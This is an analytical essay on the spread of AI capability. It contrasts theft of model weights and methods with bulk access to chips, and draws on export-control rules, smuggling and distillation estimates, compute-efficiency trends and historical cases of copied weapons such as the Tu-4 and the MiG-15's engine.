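# Small-Quantity Leakage and Bulk Access as Separate Threat Models for the Spread of AI Capability

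## Two ways AI capability spreads

A handful of companies own the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and rival firms, foreign governments and criminals all want those models' capabilities. Outsiders can get them in several ways, which differ enormously in how much data they must obtain. A finished model is a computer file, so anyone who copies it once has the whole model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, puts the files of leading models in the terabytes, which a few ordinary hard drives can hold.

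A single smuggled chip provides little capability by comparison. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest known training run as of mid-2026, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for this work, has a top rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 8,000 years, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. In practice, the training would take longer because chips rarely sustain their rated speed.

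These are examples of two threat models. In computer security, a threat model describes what an adversary wants and how they might get it. *Small-quantity leakage* is the spread of a capability through something that is useful to the recipient after one or a few copies or samples escape. *Bulk access* is the spread of a capability through something useful only in large amounts, above all computing power. The two differ in the *minimum useful quantity*, the smallest amount of an item that gives a particular recipient the capability.

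Anyone designing a control needs to know which of the two they face, because a leaky control can still do its job against bulk access. Take export controls, the laws under which a government forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a licence. US export controls bar China from buying the most advanced AI chips. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from a Washington think tank, reckoned that a laboratory needs thousands or tens of thousands of chips to build a leading model, so that holding smuggling to tens or hundreds a year would be good enough. (It did not stay there: the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s smuggled to China through 2025.)

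Enforcing a target like that takes few inspections. If *N* chips have gone missing from a stock of *S*, the number of random inspections needed to catch at least one of them with probability *p* is ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N*/*S*). For a million exported chips, 10,000 of them missing, and 90% confidence, CNAS calculated 229 inspections, or about 460 a year to cover each half-year separately. If a single missing chip were enough to do the damage, an inspector would have to check 900,000 of the million for the same confidence. A company guarding a model file has the same problem, but somewhat harder, because a thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so taking inventory would not reveal the theft.

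### How developers make a model and customers use it

*Training* is the process that produces a model. Developers start with a large network of adjustable numbers, feed it data (mostly text, for a language model), and have computers repeatedly nudge the numbers until the network's predictions are good. The learned numbers are the model's *weights*. RAND's study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

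Running the finished model to get answers is called *inference*. RAND put its cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. The weights file appeals to thieves because the victim has already paid for the training, which costs far more. RAND says a thief needs only two other things, computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the plan of the network, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights). The computing power is modest, but a one-terabyte model needs at least thirteen H100 chips just to load, since each has 80 gigabytes of memory.

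Serving a model to the public takes a large number of chips. Developers do their training and most of their inference in data centres, buildings that house many chips with the power and cooling to run them. The largest known data centre, according to Epoch AI (2026), is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate that OpenAI could use somewhat more than that across all sites at the end of 2025. Over that year, OpenAI used about half its computing for research and training and about half for inference for around a billion users. So a stolen model gives a criminal group most of what it wants, but a state that wants to use the same model across its economy still has to find chips in bulk.

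Paying customers normally don't have access to a model's weights. They send requests through an *API* (application programming interface) and receive answers. A competitor can use those answers for *distillation*, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure with language models. The distiller collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student on the pairs. If the answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, the student has more to learn from. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes a problem when an outsider does it to a competitor's model without permission.

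A distiller's *query budget* is the total number of requests it can make to the teacher, and its *data budget* is the number of distinct prompts it has available to send. Someone who asks 5,000 questions three times each has a data budget of 5,000 and a query budget of 15,000. Libon and colleagues separate the two because they have different limits. A provider can cap or monitor queries, while good new prompts take work to write regardless of what the provider does.

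### Units and licences

Chips differ in speed, so counting them says little. The *H100-equivalent* is a common unit that solves this: Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second on paper and divides it by the H100's 1,979 trillion. (The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles; shorter numbers make for faster and coarser arithmetic.)

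American export rules use a different measure, *total processing performance* or TPP. The formula in the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because manufacturers count each such step as two operations, so in practice one can take the speed on the data sheet and multiply it by the bit length. For the H100 that gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A score of 4,800 is enough on its own to put a chip in the top controlled class. Both units are paper ratings, and neither takes account of memory or of how well a cluster of chips works together.

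A threshold can also apply to a whole facility. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster sets out the terms in a note to clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around export controls by renting chips abroad instead of importing them.

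This writes the bulk-access model into law, since the government allows amounts below a threshold. It is hard to see what the equivalent threshold would be for weights, since one copy is the whole model. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification for some model weights, but the government chose not to enforce it, and the November 2026 rule removed it.

Any threshold for computing power soon becomes outdated because the minimum useful amount changes. It rises for a rival who wants to match the best models, since the computing power behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. But someone who needs only a fixed level of ability can reach it with less computing power over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites the finding that better methods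 halved the computing needed for a given performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace has held, a job that takes 8,000 H100-years would take 1,000 two years later. Limiting chips therefore does more to preserve a lead than to keep any particular capability out of reach.

### Five pathways

Capability can reach a recipient through five pathways. The last column of the table lists the *complement*, which is what the recipient must already have for the item to be useful.

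| Pathway | What must move | Does it copy at no cost? | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | One file | Yes | Chips for inference; the architecture, if the weights don't reveal it |
| Leaked algorithmic insights | Code, a document or a conversation | Yes, except for skill that lives in people's hands and heads | Chips for training, data, capable engineers |
| Copied hardware | A sample chip or machine, or its drawings | Drawings do; every working chip costs money to make | Factories, chipmaking tools, experienced staff |
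| Distillation | A teacher's answers, in an amount that is in dispute | Yes once collected, but collecting them takes queries | A base model to train, good prompts, chips |
| Acquired computing power | Chips by the thousand, or rented time on them | No | Data centres and electricity; weights to run or a method for training them |

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, on which today's language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call. Such an insight is the clearest case of small-quantity leakage because so little information has to move. The same study stresses, however, that a thief needs substantial resources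 to use it. Stolen model weights work immediately, but a training recipe is worth little without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. For those who have these resources, the recipe may be worth more than any single model because it will improve every model they build afterwards. Since chips are needed in bulk, limiting access to them can reduce the value of a secret that has already leaked.

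With hardware, much of the complement is *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by doing and that drawings, samples and documents don't convey. Hardware also shows that the threat model depends as much on how someone uses an object as on the object itself. An engineer can learn how Nvidia built the H100 by taking apart one or two, while a company that wants to train on H100s needs a warehouse full.

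Writers on AI security often class distillation with the small leaks. RAND's 2024 study defined its subject as the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, which groups imitation with theft, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list distillation among the algorithmic insights that can leak. But the distillation alleged in 2026 looks more like bulk access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and argued that distilling on such a scale itself takes advanced chips. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, as the aggrieved party and a supporter of chip export controls. Still, evidence can settle the disagreement by showing how many answers a student model needs to learn a given capability from a given base model. If a thousand are enough, a provider has almost no hope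 of telling the distiller from its ordinary customers, but if it takes millions, the provider can watch for high volume.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and RAND points out that guarding particular copies then has no value. Published ("open-weight") models also limit what a thief can gain by stealing closed ones. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight models 6–7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, so stealing one of the best closed models would give a thief a lead of about half a year over open-weight models in that field. The gap may well be different in other fields. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND had already counted at least one leading model, and arguably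 two, that leaked permanently.

### The kinds of evidence

Nobody has measured the minimum useful quantity for all five pathways, and the quality of the relevant evidence varies widely. This discussion moves from the general to the particular. It starts with theory, which can specify the conditions under which a few copies are enough, but not whether those conditions hold for AI. Completed historical cases can test those conditions, starting with weapons and nuclear designs, then chips and chipmaking machines, which are closer to AI. Distillation is the only pathway researchers can study in cheap laboratory experiments, by varying the amount of teacher output and measuring the effect on the student, though they usually use models much less capable than the best. Theft of weights and methods can't be tested this way, so the evidence there consists of technical measurements and expert ratings.

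Observations from the field come next. They concern the real actors but are much harder to check. Reports of distillation campaigns come from the companies that say they were targeted. Estimates of smuggled chips rely on indictments and press investigations. The estimate for China is 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The record of what happened after governments tightened or loosened their rules comes last because, although it is the most direct test of a control, it is also the hardest to interpret, as so much else changed in the same months.

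## Theory of when a few copies are enough

Whether one copy is enough depends on the recipient as well as the item. Almost anyone can duplicate a weights file, but only a company with an advanced factory can hope to duplicate a chip, so everyone else has to buy chips in bulk.

Complements matter just as much. For a group with no chips and no engineers, no number of copies of a training recipe is enough.

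### What the recipient already knows

One complement is *absorptive capacity*, which Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about the subject. A firm's own research therefore produces new findings and also helps it understand other people's. Existing capacity also makes it easier to build more, so a firm that drops out of a fast-moving field may later fail to see which outside discoveries matter.

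If this holds for AI, a leaked method is dangerous mainly when it reaches one of the few laboratories that already run similar experiments. An overheard remark about a new kind of attention mechanism would be very useful to a rival's engineer but useless to an ordinary burglar. That leaves fewer people to guard against, although they are the richest and most skilled.

Absorptive capacity is hard to measure, however. Researchers often use research spending as a stand-in, but spending also rises with a firm's size and ambitions. If they instead infer the capacity from successful imitation, the theory can only explain outcomes after the fact. A firm can also hire people who have the knowledge instead of building it up over years. Cohen and Levinthal wrote about commercial firms, so applying their idea to governments and criminals is an extrapolation.

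A recipient may understand an item and still get little value from it. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, point out that the value of an AI capability depends on having products, customers and access to a market. A system that raises users' engagement by 5% earns far more for a company with a billion users than for one with a thousand. A thief with no customers may have little use for a stolen recommendation system, but a criminal group that wants to break into computers doesn't need customers.

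Some of what a recipient lacks may be impossible to write down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made this case for the atom bomb in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They drew partly on interviews with weapon designers and argued that the work takes judgement, which people acquire by practising it alongside experienced colleagues. Documents alone would not pass it on to a newcomer. If every designer retired without training a successor, the world could in a sense uninvent the weapon. (Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli later made a related argument about the imitation of modern conventional weapons.)

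One objection is that a second group can learn a skill by doing, just as the first group did, with the advantage of knowing that the goal is achievable. Slow imitation also has other explanations. For example, a country that takes ten years to build a bomb may have lacked uranium or money more than judgement.

A further difficulty for AI is that a finished product gives people the benefit of tacit skill they don't have themselves. Stealing a model's weights is like stealing a working bomb, while stealing the training recipe is like stealing only the blueprint. The need for tacit knowledge may protect the recipe to some degree, but it does little to protect the weights.

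### Why leaky enforcement stops bulk buyers and not thieves

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a thief makes 20 independent attempts to steal a weights file, and that the developer's defences stop each attempt with probability 0.9. All 20 fail with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. The thief therefore gets the file with probability

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

If a buyer tries to import 100,000 chips and export officials stop the same 90%, about 10,000 arrive. The rate of enforcement that almost failed in the earlier case removes nine-tenths of the supply in this one.

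Both cases fit one formula. If a recipient makes *n* attempts, each of which succeeds with probability *s*, and needs at least *m* successes, then the chance of getting enough is

P = Σ C(n, k) sᵏ (1 − s)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. For the thief, *m* is 1 and the answer is 88%. If the buyer divides the order into 20 shipments of 5,000 and needs half of them, *m* is 10 and the answer is about seven in a million. To hold the thief's chance down to 5%, the defences would have to stop 99.7% of attempts.

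The 10,000 chips that do arrive are still useful. At their top rated speed, 100,000 H100s could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about a month, and 10,000 could finish it in about ten months. Enforcement against bulk access slows the recipient and leaves it poorer, but does not prevent it from training large models.

The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful, since every attempt on the same company meets the same staff and software. If a single flaw decided the outcome of all 20 attempts, the thief's chance of succeeding at least once would be 10% instead of 88%. In a milder case, a company's defences are equally likely to stop 99% or 81% of attempts. The average is still 90%, but the thief's chance falls to about 58%. Shared weaknesses therefore make the thief's prospects depend on which company it faces. For the chip buyer, they leave the average at 10,000 chips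 but widen the range around it. In the extreme case, the buyer gets all 100,000 one time in ten and none otherwise, so a government that had planned for a small, steady flow could face ten times the average.

The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attempts, but a patient thief can make more. Fifty attempts would raise the chance of success to 99.5%. A buyer can also keep trying, by ordering a million chips to receive 100,000. The cost depends on what happens to the other 900,000. If officials seize them, the buyer has probably paid for them, but if sellers only refuse the orders, the buyer has lost only time.

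Trying again can be cheap. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a smuggler can typically set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars in hours or days, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then sent the chips on to China. At 2,400 chips each, 42 such companies would be enough for 100,000 chips. A constant 90% therefore assumes that the government steps up its efforts whenever the smugglers do.

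Buyers and officials also learn from experience. If nine of ten smuggling routes are closed, a buyer who splits the first order evenly among all ten loses 90% of it, but can then send the whole second order by the open route and lose nothing. However, a bulk buyer has to keep using that route, which gives officials time to find and close it. A thief who has copied a weights file never needs to come back, so discovering how the theft happened protects only the next model. This difference holds even if the numbers in the example are badly wrong.

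### Shrinking requirements and moving leaders

The number of chips needed for a given capability falls over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. They write performance *p*, meaning a directly measurable score such as a language model's prediction error, as

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where *i* is the money spent on computing for training, f_h converts money into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper hardware improves f_h, and better training methods improve f_a.

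As a result, the spending required for a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it, which Pilz and colleagues call the *access effect*. The performance available for a given level of spending also rises, which they call the *performance effect*. They adapted both ideas from Tucker and colleagues, who had developed them for data instead of computing. In Tucker and colleagues' example, a system for making fake videos would do much less damage if it needed thousands of hours of footage of its victim than if it could work from as few as 32 frames, as one system at the time could.

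Image recognition has the best-documented history. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that better methods halved the computing needed to train such classifiers every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years.

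Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an eight-month halving time for language models. At that rate, a job that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years, about 1,600 in four and about one in eleven. The trend can't be relied on for eleven years, but it shows how a bulk requirement shrinks towards a small one.

This puts a rough time limit on chip controls. If a control lets through a share *s* of the chips that a buyer wants, and better methods halve the number of chips needed every *T* months, the buyer can do the original job after T × log₂(1/s) months. With *T* at eight months, blocking half the chips delays the buyer by eight months, blocking 90% by about 27, and blocking 99% by about 53. This calculation assumes that the buyer learns of new methods as they appear and gets no more chips in the meantime. CNAS concludes that controls meant to deny a particular capability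 have to cover more and more hardware, at a growing cost to exporters and their customers.

Meanwhile, the leaders also benefit from the performance effect, and they buy more chips. If the computing used for leading models keeps growing fivefold a year, it grows 25-fold in two years, and methods eight times as efficient raise the effective increase to 200-fold. Someone with a fixed stock of chips gains only the factor of eight, so a tenfold gap in effective computing would become a 250-fold gap. The buyer in the example reaches the old frontier after 27 months, but the leaders are far beyond it by then.

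A company competing to sell the best model, or a state that wants an advantage over another state's AI, cares about the gap in capability. For a group that wants to do one particular kind of harm, the leaders' progress may be irrelevant unless the leaders use it for defence. Pilz and colleagues are hopeful about defence in cybersecurity, where leaders could use stronger models to find weaknesses before attackers do. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

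The leaders' advantage also shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. Extra spending hardly improved it after that, so everyone else could catch up.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone gets better methods at the same time, then explain why this is false. Leading developers have become reluctant to publish, so new methods spread when employees change companies, when secrets leak, or when someone else has the same idea. A leader's secret method improves only the leader's performance until it spreads, and then it reduces the number of chips needed by every recipient capable of using it. The two threat models are therefore connected, because the security of algorithmic insights affects how long chip controls remain effective.

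### How fast methods improve

The eight-month figure is an average over a long period, and newer estimates vary. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using different combinations of the public recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size they tried, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains barely interacted. If they multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, which means the compute needed halved every 13 months.

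That is slower than eight months, but the largest of these runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 50 million times fewer than Grok 4. Size matters because some methods help only large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which one design saves about 10% at 10²⁰ operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. To the extent that progress takes this form, it favours those who already have the most chips. The access effect would also slow as the requirement shrank, so the last steps from a thousand chips to one could take much longer than the formula suggests. Patel and Han caution that better data may follow the opposite pattern, mattering less to large models because they have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

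The pace of improvement may have increased in 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of *pretraining loss*, a model's error in predicting text after the first and largest stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. They are given as log-perplexity, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next), so lower is better. In METR's two-line fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

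The new slope is a different quantity from the halving time. A model's loss can fall because its developer used more chips, better data or better methods, so nobody can estimate efficiency from the slope without knowing how much computing went into each model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series, a change the figures may not correct for.

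Loss also leaves out what happens after pretraining, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The omission can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

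The LessWrong post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a mundane explanation of the jump. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and put its idle computing capacity to use. If so, the steep slope reflects OpenAI catching up on delayed progress and may not last. Whichever explanation is right, the figures describe one leader's progress. They are evidence for the performance effect, but give little indication of how cheaply anyone else could now train an equally good model.

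### Keeping up with a tenth of the computing power

A laboratory with fewer chips might compensate by using them more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether this could close a tenfold gap in computing, roughly the size of the current one. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. An improvement narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one, since the ratio is still ten if both become three times as efficient.

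The poorer laboratory could try to invent better methods. Its shortage of computing gives it a reason to gamble on designs that need less, while a leader may hesitate to risk a training run that costs many times more. But testing ideas takes chips too, and AI companies use most of their computing for experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leaders, also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power. Modern language models, scaling laws (the formulas that relate a model's size and data to its performance) and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI concludes that the richer laboratories probably invent faster.

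At least one result supports the other side. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, a small developer without a giant stock of chips, matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less computing, for about $0.5 million. That more than cancels a tenfold gap with the makers of open-weight models. It doesn't show that Magic is ahead of the leading closed laboratories, whose methods are secret and may be just as efficient. The comparison also relies on prediction error before reinforcement learning, so it has the same limitation as OpenAI's loss figures.

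Copying inventions is easier than making them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several competitors had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. These cases count against the idea that tacit knowledge will protect AI methods for long. They fit better with absorptive capacity, the idea that people need related expertise to use outside knowledge, since the people who did the copying were already specialists.

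Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage. A laboratory that learned a secret on the day of a rival's release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model with it, and the rival would keep making progress during those months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more computing on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still have to find out for themselves what works. The leaders can also copy the poorer laboratories, most easily when those laboratories publish their models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows the gap several times over but does not close it.

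The argument is persuasive about the frontier, although Epoch AI calls the evidence limited. It is much less reassuring about any fixed capability. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a laboratory that always has a tenth of the leaders' compute can still use the chips it has to match what they could do 27 months earlier.

### Quantities that theory can't supply

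The formulas depend on numbers that can only come from observation. If the halving time is 13 months, as Patel and Han's small models imply, instead of eight, the delay from a control that is 90% effective rises from 27 months to about 44. The 90% figure is also invented. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China, but an interception rate can't be calculated from that estimate because nobody knows how many chips smugglers tried to move.

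Theory also cannot establish how large an obstacle missing knowledge creates. Cohen and Levinthal's argument and MacKenzie and Spinardi's both imply that an unprepared recipient will struggle, but either is consistent with a delay of six months or twenty years.

For distillation, it is still unclear how many answers a student model needs. Suppose a provider blocks 90% of a distiller's requests. If the student model needs a thousand answers, the distiller has to send 10,000 requests, which a few accounts could manage. If it needs 16 million, the number of exchanges that Anthropic reported, the distiller has to send 160 million requests, and someone has to open and pay for many more accounts.

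## Historical cases of copied weapons and leaked nuclear designs

Soviet engineers copied an American heavy bomber in about two years. Chinese engineers spent about twenty years on a stealth fighter that was still inferior to its American counterpart when it entered service, even though hackers had stolen American design data for them. Absorptive capacity and tacit knowledge could explain either outcome, so the useful evidence in each case is how much leaked, what the recipient already had, how long the copy took, and what gap remained.

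### Soviet copies of Western weapons

In 1944, three American B-29 bombers landed intact in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed there. The Soviet Union, not yet at war with Japan, interned the crews and kept the aircraft. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 and gave him two years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), Tupolev's staff took one bomber apart, kept a second as a reference and flew the third to gather data and train crews. They weighed, measured and photographed thousands of parts and analysed the material of each. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947. Soviet factories built about 850, according to CBS News' *'Piece By Piece'*.

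A few samples were therefore enough, but only because Tupolev could call on scores of design bureaus, dozens of research institutes and hundreds of factories. Soviet engine makers had built American Wright engines under licence for years, and they already had an engine that could replace the B-29's. But Soviet mills couldn't roll aluminium to American thicknesses, so engineers had to recalculate the strength of each part for metric sheet. They still kept the aircraft within 1% of its target weight. The hardest system to copy was the analogue computers that aimed the guns remotely, which needed components that no Soviet factory had ever made.

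According to Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, Soviet intelligence had already collected manuals, photographs and stolen technical papers on the B-29, so the aircraft were not the only leak.

Without the captured bombers, the Soviet air force did not expect to have a heavy bomber in service until the early 1950s, according to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*. By 1950 it had more than 270 Tu-4s, its copy of the B-29. The design was already ageing, as the B-29 had first flown in 1942, and jets began to replace the Tu-4 in 1954. But Stalin needed an aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb, and a Tu-4 dropped one in a test in October 1951. A copy that is several years behind can be enough for a recipient who wants a fixed capability.

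In spring 1946, the Soviet government asked Britain for Rolls-Royce's Nene and Derwent jet engines and the right to manufacture them. The Labour government refused the manufacturing rights, which it classed as secret, but agreed that autumn to sell the engines. Hansard (1948), the official record of debates in the British Parliament, reports that 55 engines were sent between December 1946 and January 1948, including 25 Nenes. The British government also let two Soviet inspectors check the engines' final assembly and testing for about seven months in 1947.

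Later accounts don't always match these documents. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Jet That Shocked the West* says that Prime Minister Clement Attlee offered Moscow a production licence. But Austin Low, a Conservative minister who called the sale "madness" in a 1953 debate, told Parliament that Labour had refused to grant a licence. He had strong reason to mention such an offer if he knew of it.

Soviet factories were copying German jet engines by 1946, but the designers of the MiG-15 fighter needed a better engine for their airframe. According to Low in Hansard (1953), the Soviet Union had a MiG-15 prototype with a Nene engine by July 1948. By October 1949, the fighter had reached squadrons and Soviet factories were producing an almost exact copy of the Nene in quantity. This took less than three years from the first delivery, although problems with the metals forced a slight redesign. Another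 minister reported in Hansard (1951) that British experts had examined MiG-15 parts captured in the Korean War and found that Soviet engineers had developed some of the copies to give more thrust than the original.

Low estimated that Britain's lead in this type of engine fell from about five years in 1946 to three or less in 1949. His senior colleague Duncan Sandys told Parliament that the sale had shortened the lead by two years, according to Hansard (1953). Both were Conservatives blaming their Labour predecessors, so they had a motive to give a high figure. George Wigg, a Labour member, replied that the real secret was manufacturing know-how, which nobody could get from an engine, and that without the Nene the Soviet Union might have made more of its captured German designs. Low found no evidence that the Nene had distracted Soviet engineers from the German work. The copies in Korea are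 strong evidence against Wigg's claim about know-how, because the Soviet Union produced the engine even though the drawings were withheld, which may have slowed the work.

The third case has the smallest leak and the weakest documentation. In September 1958 a Taiwanese pilot hit a Chinese MiG-17 with a Sidewinder, a new American heat-seeking missile, which lodged in the aircraft without exploding. China passed it to the Soviet Union, whose engineers copied it as the K-13. MiGFlug's *How a Dud Sidewinder Armed the Soviets* dates the recovery to 28 September and the copy's entry into service to 1960. MiGFlug sells flights in military jets, so its dates are less trustworthy than Parliament's. Still, a delay of about two years is plausible, because the missile was small and fairly simple and the Soviet Union already made its own air-to-air missiles. The Soviet engineers copied an early model,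 which American engineers went on to improve.

The same country made all three copies within fifteen years. It had a large arms industry and a government that could order hundreds of factories to drop other work. A poorer recipient with the same samples might have achieved nothing.

### Whether modern weapons are too complex to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this sort of copying has become much harder. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component can interfere with others, so the possible problems grow faster than the number of parts. Three hundred parts make about 45,000 pairs, while 300,000 parts make 45 billion. Engineers have to find the minority of pairs that interact.

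As a result, the imitator needs a bigger and more specialised complement of machinery and skill. In the early twentieth century, a firm that made sewing machines or bicycles could use much of the same machinery and skill to make cars, and car makers could soon build aircraft engines. By contrast, three screws that protrude by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar, and few civilian factories have any reason to work that precisely. During the Cold War, John Walker's spy ring gave the Soviet Union information about the quiet propellers of American submarines, but Soviet machine tools weren't accurate enough to make such propellers.

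Tacit knowledge also comes to be held by large teams rather than individuals. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, so a defector could carry away only a fraction of what they knew. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. When the United States tried to make more of a nuclear-warhead material code-named Fogbank, it had few records of the process, and almost all the experienced staff had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

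Gilli and Gilli test the argument by comparing two rising powers. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, the first of a new type of battleship, which outclassed everything afloat. The German navy had limited access to British technology and ignored much of the intelligence it did receive, yet it matched the ship in three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

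China had far more help with its stealth fighter, the J-20. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes from Pentagon servers, including designs for American stealth fighters. Its engineers had access to an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and Western aerospace companies set up joint ventures in the country. China also spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015. But when the J-20 entered service in 2017, it had old, underpowered engines and was easier to detect than the American F-22. The engines in an earlier Chinese copy of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the original.

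The stolen files described an aircraft that China still had to build, so Gilli and Gilli's argument applies much better to chips, and perhaps to training methods, than to model weights.

The contrast between Germany and China is also smaller than it looks, because the originals took different amounts of time to develop. The F-22 entered service about twenty years after its programme began, and the J-20 took about as long. The B-29 first flew a little over two and a half years after the US Army's request to Boeing in early 1940, and Tupolev took nearly two years to copy it. Relative to its original, the Soviet copy was only modestly faster than the Chinese one. Much of what Gilli and Gilli describe as the growing difficulty of imitation may be the growing difficulty of making advanced weapons at all.

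They also conclude that China saved 14–20%, but their prices of $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22 imply a saving of 16–30%. That is still modest given how much data was stolen.

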